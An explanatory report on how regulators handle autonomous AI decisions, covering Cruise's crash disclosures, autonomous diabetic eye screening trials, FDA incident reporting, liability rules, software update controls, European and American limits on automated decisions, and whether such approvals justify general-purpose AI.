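Cruise staff met California's DMV, NHTSA and city officials the next day. By then, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. The staff planned to play a video of the crash instead of explaining what happened. Connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

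The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and the company showed journalists a version of the video that ended before the dragging began.

On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permit, and on 26 October the company stopped driverless operations across the country.

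In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its whole fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles. At that rate, the fleet would have a 61% to 95% chance of driving that far without such a crash, so testing in California was unlikely to reveal the fault.

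Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and the CPUC $112,500.

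Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than paying those sums. Its chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise could fix the fault behind the dragging with a software update, as Waymo tried to do with school buses, but regaining the DMV's trust was much harder. The DMV relies on companies for crash footage, test results and the safety case, so once it doubts what a company tells it, it has little basis for leaving the permit in force. Waymo's favourable crash record also depends on honest reporting, although police reports and other drivers' accounts provide some check on the more serious crashes.

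### Autonomous eye screening in ordinary clinics

Eye software can prevent blindness only if patients take the test and those with disease then reach a specialist. Two randomised trials have tested whether the software helps with these steps.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 at an American diabetes centre to one of two groups. One group had an autonomous AI eye exam during their diabetes appointment. The other got a referral to an eye-care provider and education about why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an exam (95% interval 95.5–100%), compared with 22% of the 83 in the other group (95% interval 14–32%).

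The exam took place on the spot, which makes the 100% figure less surprising. An on-the-spot exam also spares families a second appointment, which is the product's main advantage.

Of the 25 people in the AI group with an abnormal result, 16 (64%) went on to see an eye-care provider and nine did not. The paper compares the 64% with 22% of the control group, but the control figure covers everyone in that group, most of whom had no reason to think anything was wrong. At least 16 people in the AI group and about 18 in the control group saw a provider. The software may not have increased the number of people who went, but it meant that many of those who did had an abnormal result.

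The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda tested whether faster results bring more patients to a specialist. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, the software screened 827 people with diabetes, and 275 needed a referral. Half of these learned the result immediately, while the others waited for a human grader. In the first group, 51.5% attended the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second. The difference, about one extra patient for every eight referred, was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). The trial shows the value of a quick result, which a human grader on site could also provide.

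Non-randomised studies point the same way. Johns Hopkins Medicine began introducing autonomous screening at some of its primary care sites in 2020. Huang and colleagues compared about 5,500 patients with diabetes at those sites with about 12,000 at sites without AI. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients tested each year rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the AI sites. Among Black patients, testing rose by about 12 points at the AI sites and barely changed at the others. The sites weren't chosen at random, and the pandemic disrupted care during this period, so some of the difference may have other causes.

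*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* pooled six studies and includes a smaller American comparison, in which 99 of 279 patients (35.5%) saw a specialist within three months of AI-assisted screening, compared with 14 of 117 (12%) without it. Almost two-thirds of the patients screened with AI still did not see a specialist within that time. Human graders also took part, so this wasn't a test of the software deciding alone.

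Unusable images can be a much bigger problem in a busy clinic than in a trial. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that the software could grade 96% of participants in the original IDx-DR trial. Operators in that trial, however, could try repeatedly and use drops to widen the pupils. When Google introduced its retinal software in clinics in Thailand, the software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. Beede and colleagues, who studied the clinics in 2018 and 2019, found that nurses often had to take photographs in poorly lit rooms. Patients with rejected images had to travel to a specialist, even when a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy.

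Accuracy has remained reasonably good in large screening programmes. In a Thai national programme with 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, a real-time system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. Retina specialists reviewed its results, so the system did not make decisions on its own.

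In England, Heydon and colleagues ran EyeArt on 30,405 consecutive screening visits. It found 95.7% of the cases that needed a referral or couldn't be graded, including every case of the most advanced disease. But its specificity was only 54%, so it would have flagged nearly half of the people who needed no referral. Its specificity in the American trial was 85.6%, although the English study used different disease categories and judged the software against human graders' routine decisions. England planned to use the software to sort images before human grading, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of a grader's time, whereas an American clinic that acted on the same result would send the patient to a specialist.

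None of these studies measured how much disease an FDA-authorised product misses when American clinics use it without a specialist. Such products have been used on few patients so far. Wu and colleagues found about 15,000 insurance claims for autonomous retinal screening up to June 2023, more than five years after the FDA authorised IDx-DR. Roughly 38 million Americans have diabetes. Use has probably grown since then.

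### Why missed diagnoses rarely appear in the FDA's records

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving all kinds of medical devices in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether a system designed for devices in general can capture problems specific to AI.

The reports can show that something went wrong but not how often. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm to a patient, 9% described disruption to care and 4% described near misses. Nobody knows how many times clinics used the devices without an incident, or how many incidents they never reported. Waymo's critics and supporters, by contrast, can calculate a crash rate because they know how many miles its cars have driven.

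*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that companies had recalled 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices (4.8%), half of them within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a publicly reported study of clinical performance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that about half of AI devices in general have one. Companies therefore recalled roughly 3% of the devices with a public study and 7% of those without. The difference might reflect better testing or the types of device that tend to have studies. A recall can also be a minor software correction, and a low recall rate may only mean that nobody has found the faults.

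A missed case of retinopathy is especially unlikely to lead to a report. The patient feels well and goes home with advice to return in a year. If a specialist later finds the disease, it may have developed since the test. To show that the software missed it, someone would have to find the original photographs and have an expert grade them.

A clinic may see no reason to report a case that IDx-DR misses, because the device's published sensitivity is about 87% and it will miss some cases even when it works as described. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but federal rules exempt doctors' offices, where much of this screening takes place. The manufacturer must report the serious harms it learns about, but it usually depends on the clinic to tell it.

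### What trials and operating records can each detect

In the IDx-DR trial, every participant had a second, better set of photographs taken, regardless of the software's result. Clinics don't do this. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the disease, an ordinary clinic would learn from specialists that about half of the software's referrals were correct, but it would not find out that 13 of the 818 people told to come back in a year had the disease. Ten years of such records would not reduce the uncertainty about the software's sensitivity.

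Randomised trials can also separate the effect of the software from everything else that changes when a clinic adopts it. There are no such trials for driverless cars, because nobody assigns journeys at random to a Waymo or a human driver. Researchers have to construct a human benchmark instead, which can lead to disagreements like the one over San Francisco.

On the other hand, no feasible trial would have found Cruise's fault, which might occur once in 10 million miles or less often. Operating records can also reveal problems that a trial's designers didn't think to measure, such as cars that stop for a school bus and then drive on. Relying on these records works best when someone outside the company can see the failure. Bus cameras recorded Waymo's violations, and the school district had good reason to report them.

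Eye screening has no such independent check, but a regulator could create one by having an expert centre grade a random sample of the negative results. If 10% of patients have the disease and the software's sensitivity is 87%, graders should find about 15 missed cases in every 1,000 negative results, or about 28 if sensitivity has fallen to 77%. Grading a few thousand photographs a year would be enough to detect a decline of that size, but the FDA's special controls for these products don't require anyone to check for one.

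## Liability, updates and decisions the law keeps for people

When no person approves a decision, an injured patient or pedestrian may have no individual to blame. Lawmakers and professional bodies mostly want the company behind the system to take responsibility, but companies vary widely in how much they have accepted.

### Who answers for an error

Since 2019, American Medical Association policy has held that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, and that they must accept that liability, insure against it and reflect it in their contracts. The reasoning is that a family doctor who uses IDx-DR usually can't judge whether it has read a photograph correctly, whereas the developer chose the training data and the threshold for referral. With assistive AI, a doctor can evaluate the advice, so most legal experts hold the doctor responsible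 for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*.

The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in how liability is divided. Its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024) strongly opposes creating new liability for doctors who use AI. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* reports that AMA delegates voted in June 2026 to seek laws under which autonomous tools work "at the direction of the treating physician". These positions are hard to reconcile, because a doctor who directs a tool has some control over it, and courts often base liability on control.

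Imaging Technology News reported that IDx bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports that IDx's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues proposed holding the maker liable when a clinic uses autonomous AI properly and for its authorised purpose. The clinic would be liable for misuse, such as photographing patients with the wrong camera.

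The insurance doesn't mean that every patient with a missed diagnosis gets compensation. IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 cases in its main trial, so a single miss is weak evidence that the software was defective or the company careless. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023), Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff, give testing software on the data that trained it as an example of carelessness. They add that a developer could break its contract if the software performs below the level the FDA cleared, but that developers may also negotiate limits on what they owe a hospital.

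Saenz and colleagues also describe an analysis of eight situations in which a doctor uses such software. Legal scholars expected doctors to risk liability in only two: rejecting correct, standard advice, and following incorrect, unusual advice. Mock jurors often excused doctors who followed incorrect, unusual advice. If real juries agree, doctors have a legal reason to follow the software even when they have doubts.

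The European Union is making it easier to bring claims against developers. Its new product liability rules cover software, including AI, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but needn't show that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Makers are also liable for defects that their updates introduce. According to *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, the degree of autonomy declared in a product's CE marking doesn't directly determine who is liable.

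Britain has separated criminal responsibility from compensation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat will have immunity from offences such as speeding while an authorised car drives itself. That person must still insure the car, stay fit to drive and take over when prompted. The regulator can instead fine the company responsible for the car's driving or withdraw the authorisation. Under a 2018 act, an injured cyclist can claim from the car's insurer without proving a software fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

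*Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that a driverless car made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno, California, in September 2025, and the officers had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, California police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington. Manufacturers must also prove that they could pay damages.

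Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is how the state uses the information. The notices could help the DMV find violations that cause no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. The department can then restrict or revoke a permit, which hurt Cruise far more than its fines did.

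### Did Doctronic drop its disclaimers?

Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserved patients' legal remedies, but the company tried to limit them in its own terms. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* pointed out that those terms disclaimed liability for the system. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed making the company change them. Doctronic had substantially changed its *Terms of Service* by late June, and the main changes were still in place in late November.

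| What Utah asked for | What the terms now say about renewals |
|---|---|
| Delete the statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | The statement is gone |
| Stop denying a doctor–patient relationship | The patient has a relationship with the named doctor, and each renewal counts as that doctor's practice of medicine |
| Lift the damages cap of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater | The cap doesn't apply, but liability can't exceed the limits of the relevant insurance |

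Doctronic therefore dropped the malpractice disclaimer and replaced the $200 cap. A renewal costs $4, so under the old terms a seriously injured patient might have been able to claim only $200. The new limit is probably much higher, but it depends on insurance policies whose value the terms don't give.

The terms still exclude punitive and indirect damages where the law allows. They also require individual arbitration for most disputes and rule out class actions. Patients can opt out of arbitration by writing to Doctronic within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. In its memorandum, Utah didn't ask the company to remove these provisions.

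An August article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reported that Doctronic's terms denied a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The article probably relied on an older version of the terms. It also argued that responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted doctor, the state, the pharmacy and the patient, whereas one doctor is clearly responsible for an ordinary renewal. It added that Utah had relieved Doctronic of the usual duty to keep and provide each patient's medical record, which a patient who sues might need as evidence. In its current terms, however, Doctronic promises to keep the clinical records the law requires.

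Doctronic names a licensed doctor as the prescriber "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". A source told Drug Topics (2026) that Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its doctors are liable for problems the software causes. This gives patients someone to sue, but the doctor may have had no chance to prevent the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person, who takes the blame for a system they barely control, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

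Utah reduces this risk by requiring companies to insure or self-insure, and by promising not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber. Doctronic must also hold the state's offices harmless from claims arising from the pilot.

### What happens when the approved software changes

A company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The company describes future changes in the plan, and the FDA reviews it together with the device. The company can then make those changes without another review. In its AI guidance, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

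Suppose a company sells eye-screening software that works with one camera:

1. **It describes the changes.** It wants to retrain the software on new photographs and add a second, similar camera. It can't use the plan to add glaucoma screening, which would change the intended use.
2. **It writes the protocol.** Experts will grade the new photographs, and engineers will set aside 300 patients with the disease and 1,000 without it for testing. An update passes only if the lower 95% confidence limits are above 82% for sensitivity and 86% for specificity.
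3. **It assesses the risks.** Training on pictures from the new camera might make the software worse with the old one, so the protocol requires separate tests for each.
4. **The FDA authorises the device and the plan.**
5. **The company retrains and tests the software.** With each camera, the new version finds 267 of the 300 cases, or 89%, with a lower limit of about 85%. It clears 905 of the 1,000 healthy patients, with a lower limit of about 89%.
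6. **It releases the update.** It records the results and tells users what has changed.

If the new version had found only 250 cases, the lower limit would have been about 79%. The company would have had to keep the old version, try again or apply to the FDA separately.

Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a maker doesn't need a new assessment for changes that it specified and the assessor accepted in the original one.

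California instead lists seven kinds of change that require a permit modification, from the level of automation to the days of operation, according to Covington. A modification brings additional mileage, safety-case and documentation requirements, so companies may have to plan technical changes well ahead. In Utah, Doctronic needs written approval to amend the proposal that sets out its procedures and safeguards, but a new version of the software could make different decisions while following the same written steps.

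### Why frequent retraining strains these rules

A change control plan works best when a company makes a few changes that it can describe in advance. A company that retrains every month has to test 12 versions a year, and a bad version could pass any of these tests by luck. Suppose every version's true sensitivity is exactly at the unacceptable level, and each version has a 2.5% chance of passing its test. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%.

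Reusing the same test patients creates another problem, because engineers see which versions do well and may gradually fit the software to that group. Testing on new patients each time would avoid this, but it is expensive. The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people to get 198 with the disease who could be included in the main analysis. Repeating it every month would take 10,800 people a year.

Small declines can also add up. If a plan allows each version to be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower the software's sensitivity from 87% to 77%. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this.

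A mileage requirement could also delay a small company for weeks while giving the regulator little evidence about rare failures in a large fleet. If a change required another 50,000 miles of testing, ten cars driving 100 miles a day would need 50 days, but 3,000 cars driving at the same rate would need only four hours.

Retraining also makes a good safety record harder to interpret, because many of Waymo's 271 million driverless miles were driven on older software. A regulator could require new evidence for every update, but that would also delay repairs. Waymo had already updated its cars when it filed the school bus recall. Waiting for a full review would have left the known fault on the road for longer, but it might have revealed that the repair was inadequate.

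Henry reports that the AMA wants the tools health insurers use to be audited again whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change materially, and at least once a year. An annual audit would catch gradual declines in performance that no single update makes obvious. But if a model is retrained monthly, the audited version could soon be out of date.

### European limits on automated decisions

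Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data face stricter conditions.

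SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 simply by having another company's employee act on its software's output.

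Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The article usually doesn't require a person to sign off on each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

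These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now make significant automated decisions on more legal grounds, as long as they tell people, let them contest the result and offer human intervention. The tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so the change helps a bank that automates loans more than a hospital that lets DERM discharge patients. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a decision with only a token human signature still counts as solely automated.

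### American limits on insurers and AI therapists

American states have mostly regulated particular uses. A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. The American Medical Association opposes replacing a doctor's review with autonomous AI in coverage decisions, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

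In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative and some supporting work. Nevada has also restricted AI in mental health care. In both states, Doctronic stops its general chatbot from answering mental health questions, though patients can still consult its doctors.

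Some states are also protecting professional titles and licences. Oregon has barred AI from using titles such as "nurse", according to AJMC (2026). Federal drug-labelling law may reserve prescribing for licensed people even if a state allows AI to do it. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that raises this concern about Doctronic.

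### Is it easier to automate a yes than a no?

Insurance law often treats automated approval more leniently than automated refusal. The California law restricts refusals and delays, so software may still approve a claim. Germany's data protection law explicitly lets an insurer decide a claim automatically if the customer gets what they asked for. The reason for the difference is that a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

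Not every law distinguishes between welcome and unwelcome decisions. Article 22 covers all sufficiently serious decisions, whether or not the person welcomes the result, while the EU's separate rules for police specifically mention decisions with an "adverse legal effect".

Medical screening doesn't follow the pattern either. The only decision hospitals let DERM make alone is to discharge a patient, which effectively refuses them an appointment with a dermatologist. Regulators accepted this because they thought DERM was unlikely to miss a cancer.

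Doctronic's software fits the pattern more closely, because it can approve a renewal or pass the request to a doctor. But an approval can harm a patient whose medicine is no longer safe, and the Utah medical board objected mainly to approvals. The case for automating approvals is therefore strongest when the organisation that makes a mistake would bear most of the consequences.

### Rules and discretion

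Germany's Administrative Procedure Act most clearly supports the second pattern, that rule-bound decisions are easier to automate than discretionary ones. Since 2017, the Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement.

For example, the authority has to register a car if the owner has proved their identity, insured the car and met the other conditions. Software can check each of these. A permit for a street festival is different if an official has to weigh the organisers' plans against noise and the neighbours' interests.

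Germany follows a similar idea in requiring a technical supervisor to approve any manoeuvre in which a driverless car would break a traffic rule. The American therapy laws fit this idea too. Utah lets Legion Health's software renew some psychiatric medicines from a fixed list, but Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy, where the right response depends much more on the person and the conversation.

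But the German rule isn't universal even in Germany, where the corresponding provisions on tax and social benefits don't explicitly exclude discretion. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act also allows automated decisions without excluding discretion. Driverless cars are a bigger exception, because even ordinary driving takes judgement about things no law fully covers, such as pedestrians' gestures. Software that diagnoses retinopathy from photographs also relies on patterns it has learned from examples.

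These systems have a standard by which other people can often recognise mistakes. A reading centre can grade the photographs again, and investigators can examine a crash. Regulators seem to care more about whether decisions can be checked in this way than about whether the software follows written rules.

A decision can follow a rule and still be a bad one. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' income by spreading their annual earnings evenly across the year. If someone earned A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, the calculation treated them as earning A$1,000 every two weeks all year, including while they were unemployed. The government used this method to raise hundreds of thousands of debts before conceding that the method was unlawful.

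### Does the required person really decide?

Critics argue that when a law requires a human decision, a person often just signs off on the software's decision. In a 2022 review of 41 policies on government algorithms, Ben Green of the University of Michigan concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He warned that the policies can also make flawed software look acceptable.

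The AMA cites ProPublica's report that the insurer Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each one, or 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process applied to routine claims after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care, but 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to read a medical record.

From 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The low rate doesn't prove that staff approved results without checking them, because the software might have been right nearly every time.

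An experiment can separate these explanations by including deliberate mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figure fell from 82% to 45%.

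If reviewers corrected only a fifth of a system's mistakes, human sign-off would reduce 50 mistakes in every 1,000 cases to 40, a much smaller improvement than most patients would expect from a doctor's approval.

Defenders of human review can cite cases where people disagreed with software. The dermatologists at two NHS trusts overturned up to half of DERM's discharges. They were often too cautious, but they were clearly not just signing off on its decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied staff at an American child welfare agency whose software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong.

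Human review can therefore work, but probably only when reviewers have enough time, independent information and real freedom to disagree. The Utah AI office says many ordinary prescription renewals don't meet those conditions either.

Regulators could test whether a required reviewer is useful. Airports add images of weapons to luggage X-rays to see whether staff notice them. An insurer or clinic could likewise add a few invented cases with known mistakes to its reviewers' queue and report how many the reviewers catch.

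## Whether these approvals are a precedent for general-purpose AI

Each approval so far covers a particular kind of decision, but some companies want AI to do much more. Perrone reports that Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, envisions AI taking over many routine medical tasks, including ordering and analysing tests, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients. A system that did all this would come close to *general-purpose AI*, a model that can attempt many kinds of task, including ones nobody specified beforehand.

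The argument that existing approvals justify giving such a model decision authority has three steps:

1. Regulators let software decide without human sign-off where it did well enough against an accepted comparator.
2. General-purpose models now do well enough on many tasks.
3. Regulators should therefore let general-purpose models decide too, across a wide range of tasks.

Critics also expect narrow approvals to lead to wider ones. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes Michelle Mello, who wrote that Utah's pilot might be "the proverbial camel's nose in the tent".

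### What the approvals rested on besides performance

Regulators didn't always have proof that a system performed well before they approved it. California let Waymo charge for driverless rides before anyone could know whether its cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers. Utah agreed to let Doctronic's software renew prescriptions before anyone had published a comparison of its renewals with doctors' renewals. Regulators could tolerate this uncertainty partly because of the kind of task they were handing over.

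Most of the approvals covered a fixed task, which made testing practical. IDx enrolled 900 people to measure how well its software answers one question about one disease. A general-purpose model doing a family doctor's work would make decisions about hundreds of conditions. If 500 kinds of decision each needed a trial of that size, testing the model would take 450,000 participants, and a major update could mean repeating the trials.

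One large trial of mixed cases would be cheaper, but it could hide serious weaknesses. Suppose 1% of patients ask about a particular blood thinner and the model gives half of them the wrong dose. That adds only half a percentage point to its overall error rate. A trial of 500 patients would include about five who ask about the drug, and researchers could easily overlook the two or three who get the wrong dose.

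People could usually check the software's decisions too, by grading the photographs again, taking a biopsy or investigating a crash. The software also had a fallback for cases it couldn't handle. IDx-DR refers patients whose pictures it can't grade, DERM passes suspicious lesions to a dermatologist, and a driverless car can stop.

Driverless cars are the best precedent for a broader approval, because regulators allowed them even though nobody can list every situation a car will meet. But the car has the same job on every trip, its permit limits where it can go, and other people notice when it crashes. It can also usually pull over. An AI that manages chemotherapy has no equivalent safe fallback, because delaying treatment can be as harmful as choosing the wrong one. It could escalate the case to a doctor, but in places without enough doctors the patient would still have to wait.

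### How well language models do in clinical studies

Language models have beaten doctors in some recent studies, but none of the four below let a model treat real patients by itself.

Tu and colleagues (2025) compared AMIE, a Google language model for medical consultations, with 20 primary care doctors. AMIE and the doctors held text conversations with actors who played patients in 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors weren't used to consulting by text, so the format gave AMIE an advantage.

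In the same year, Microsoft researchers reported that their diagnostic system solved up to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors averaged 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines.

A larger study (Korom et al., 2025) examined AI as an adviser, using 39,849 visits to ordinary clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries. The clinicians still made every decision, so the study supports assistive AI much more than autonomous AI.

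Bean and colleagues (2026) found that a language model can do much worse with an ordinary user than by itself. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the three models tested named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. Some users left out important details, and others ignored good suggestions.

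The models in that study date from 2024. Today's are much better and may ask better questions. But Doctronic's chatbot also depends on what patients tell it, so a regulator should want tests with real patients as well as tests on written case summaries.

### Accuracy on one try and reliability over many

An autonomous system has to be right repeatedly, and average accuracy can hide how often it fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

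The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The Google researchers then calculated how often each model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The average for those five models was 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

These figures are weak evidence about error rates in medicine, because the questions aren't medical and the researchers chose ones that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. People scored 90.8% on a single try, even though the researchers had dropped every question that more than one of four people missed. Nobody tested people on 16 tries, but someone with that score who made mistakes at random would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time.

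The detailed results are more useful to a regulator. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries, and 97.5% correctly on all four. Nearly all its mistakes were therefore repeatable, and asking again would rarely expose them. Such a model could give the same wrong answer to every patient with a particular problem, whereas a tired doctor who makes a mistake may treat the next similar patient correctly.

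The models also seldom gave a clear sign that they were stuck, declining to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses. Nobody had told them they could pass a question to a person, so they might do better with that instruction. But escalation is the main safeguard in Utah's pilot, and it works only if the software flags the cases it is likely to get wrong.

### Removing sign-off leaves people free to overrule

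Even if a general-purpose model performed well enough, the existing approvals would be poor support for letting it make decisions that people couldn't reverse. Most of them remove the need for someone to review each decision beforehand, but people can still intervene afterwards. A doctor can still refer a patient whom IDx-DR cleared, a passenger can end a Waymo ride early, and a Doctronic user can ask for a human doctor. California's DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads with one order. TCAS is a rare exception because pilots must obey it even over an air traffic controller, but its instructions concern only whether the aircraft climbs or descends.

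People also need a practical alternative before they can overrule a system. A clinic that stops using IDx-DR can send its patients to an eye specialist, as it did before. If an AI provided most of the primary care in a rural county, switching it off might leave patients with no one to treat them.

Clinicians who hand over most of their decisions might also lose the ability to tell when the AI is wrong. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, raised this risk in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. He also mentioned "never-skilling", in which new clinicians never learn the skill. Broad approval could therefore weaken the safeguard that made the narrow approvals acceptable.

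### Scoring decisions that depend on values

The eye trials had a reference standard because experts broadly agree on what diabetic retinopathy looks like. Many medical decisions also depend on what the patient wants. Suppose a blood thinner would prevent three strokes and cause two serious bleeds in every 100 frail patients. Researchers can check those numbers, but whether a particular 85-year-old should take the drug also depends on how much that patient fears a stroke compared with a bleed.

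A panel of doctors doesn't solve the problem. If six of ten would prescribe the drug and four wouldn't, a majority vote counts every refusal as a mistake. An AI that always prescribed the drug would get a perfect score while ignoring its patients' wishes.

It would be better to test the AI's grasp of the facts separately from its response to patients' preferences. Experts could check its risk estimates. Testers could then present the same medical facts with different patient preferences and see whether the recommendation changes. ADVOCATE, a federal programme to build an AI for heart patients, has a similar target for its AI, which must adapt effectively to patients' preferences in more than 95% of interactions.

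This approach works when a decision mainly affects one person who can say what they want. It doesn't help decide which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed, or whether to allow a street festival that the neighbours oppose. No expert panel can supply the right answer to those questions. People accept the outcome largely because an accountable official decided the matter and they can challenge the decision. A general-purpose AI with wide authority would face many such decisions, and none of the approvals so far gives regulators a way to score them.

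### Licensing AI the way states license doctors

Supporters of wider authority reasonably reply that medical devices are the wrong comparison. Doctors pass exams, treat patients under supervision for several years, and then get a licence that covers medicine in general, without a separate trial for every disease. Patients accept that their doctor will meet problems that no exam covered.

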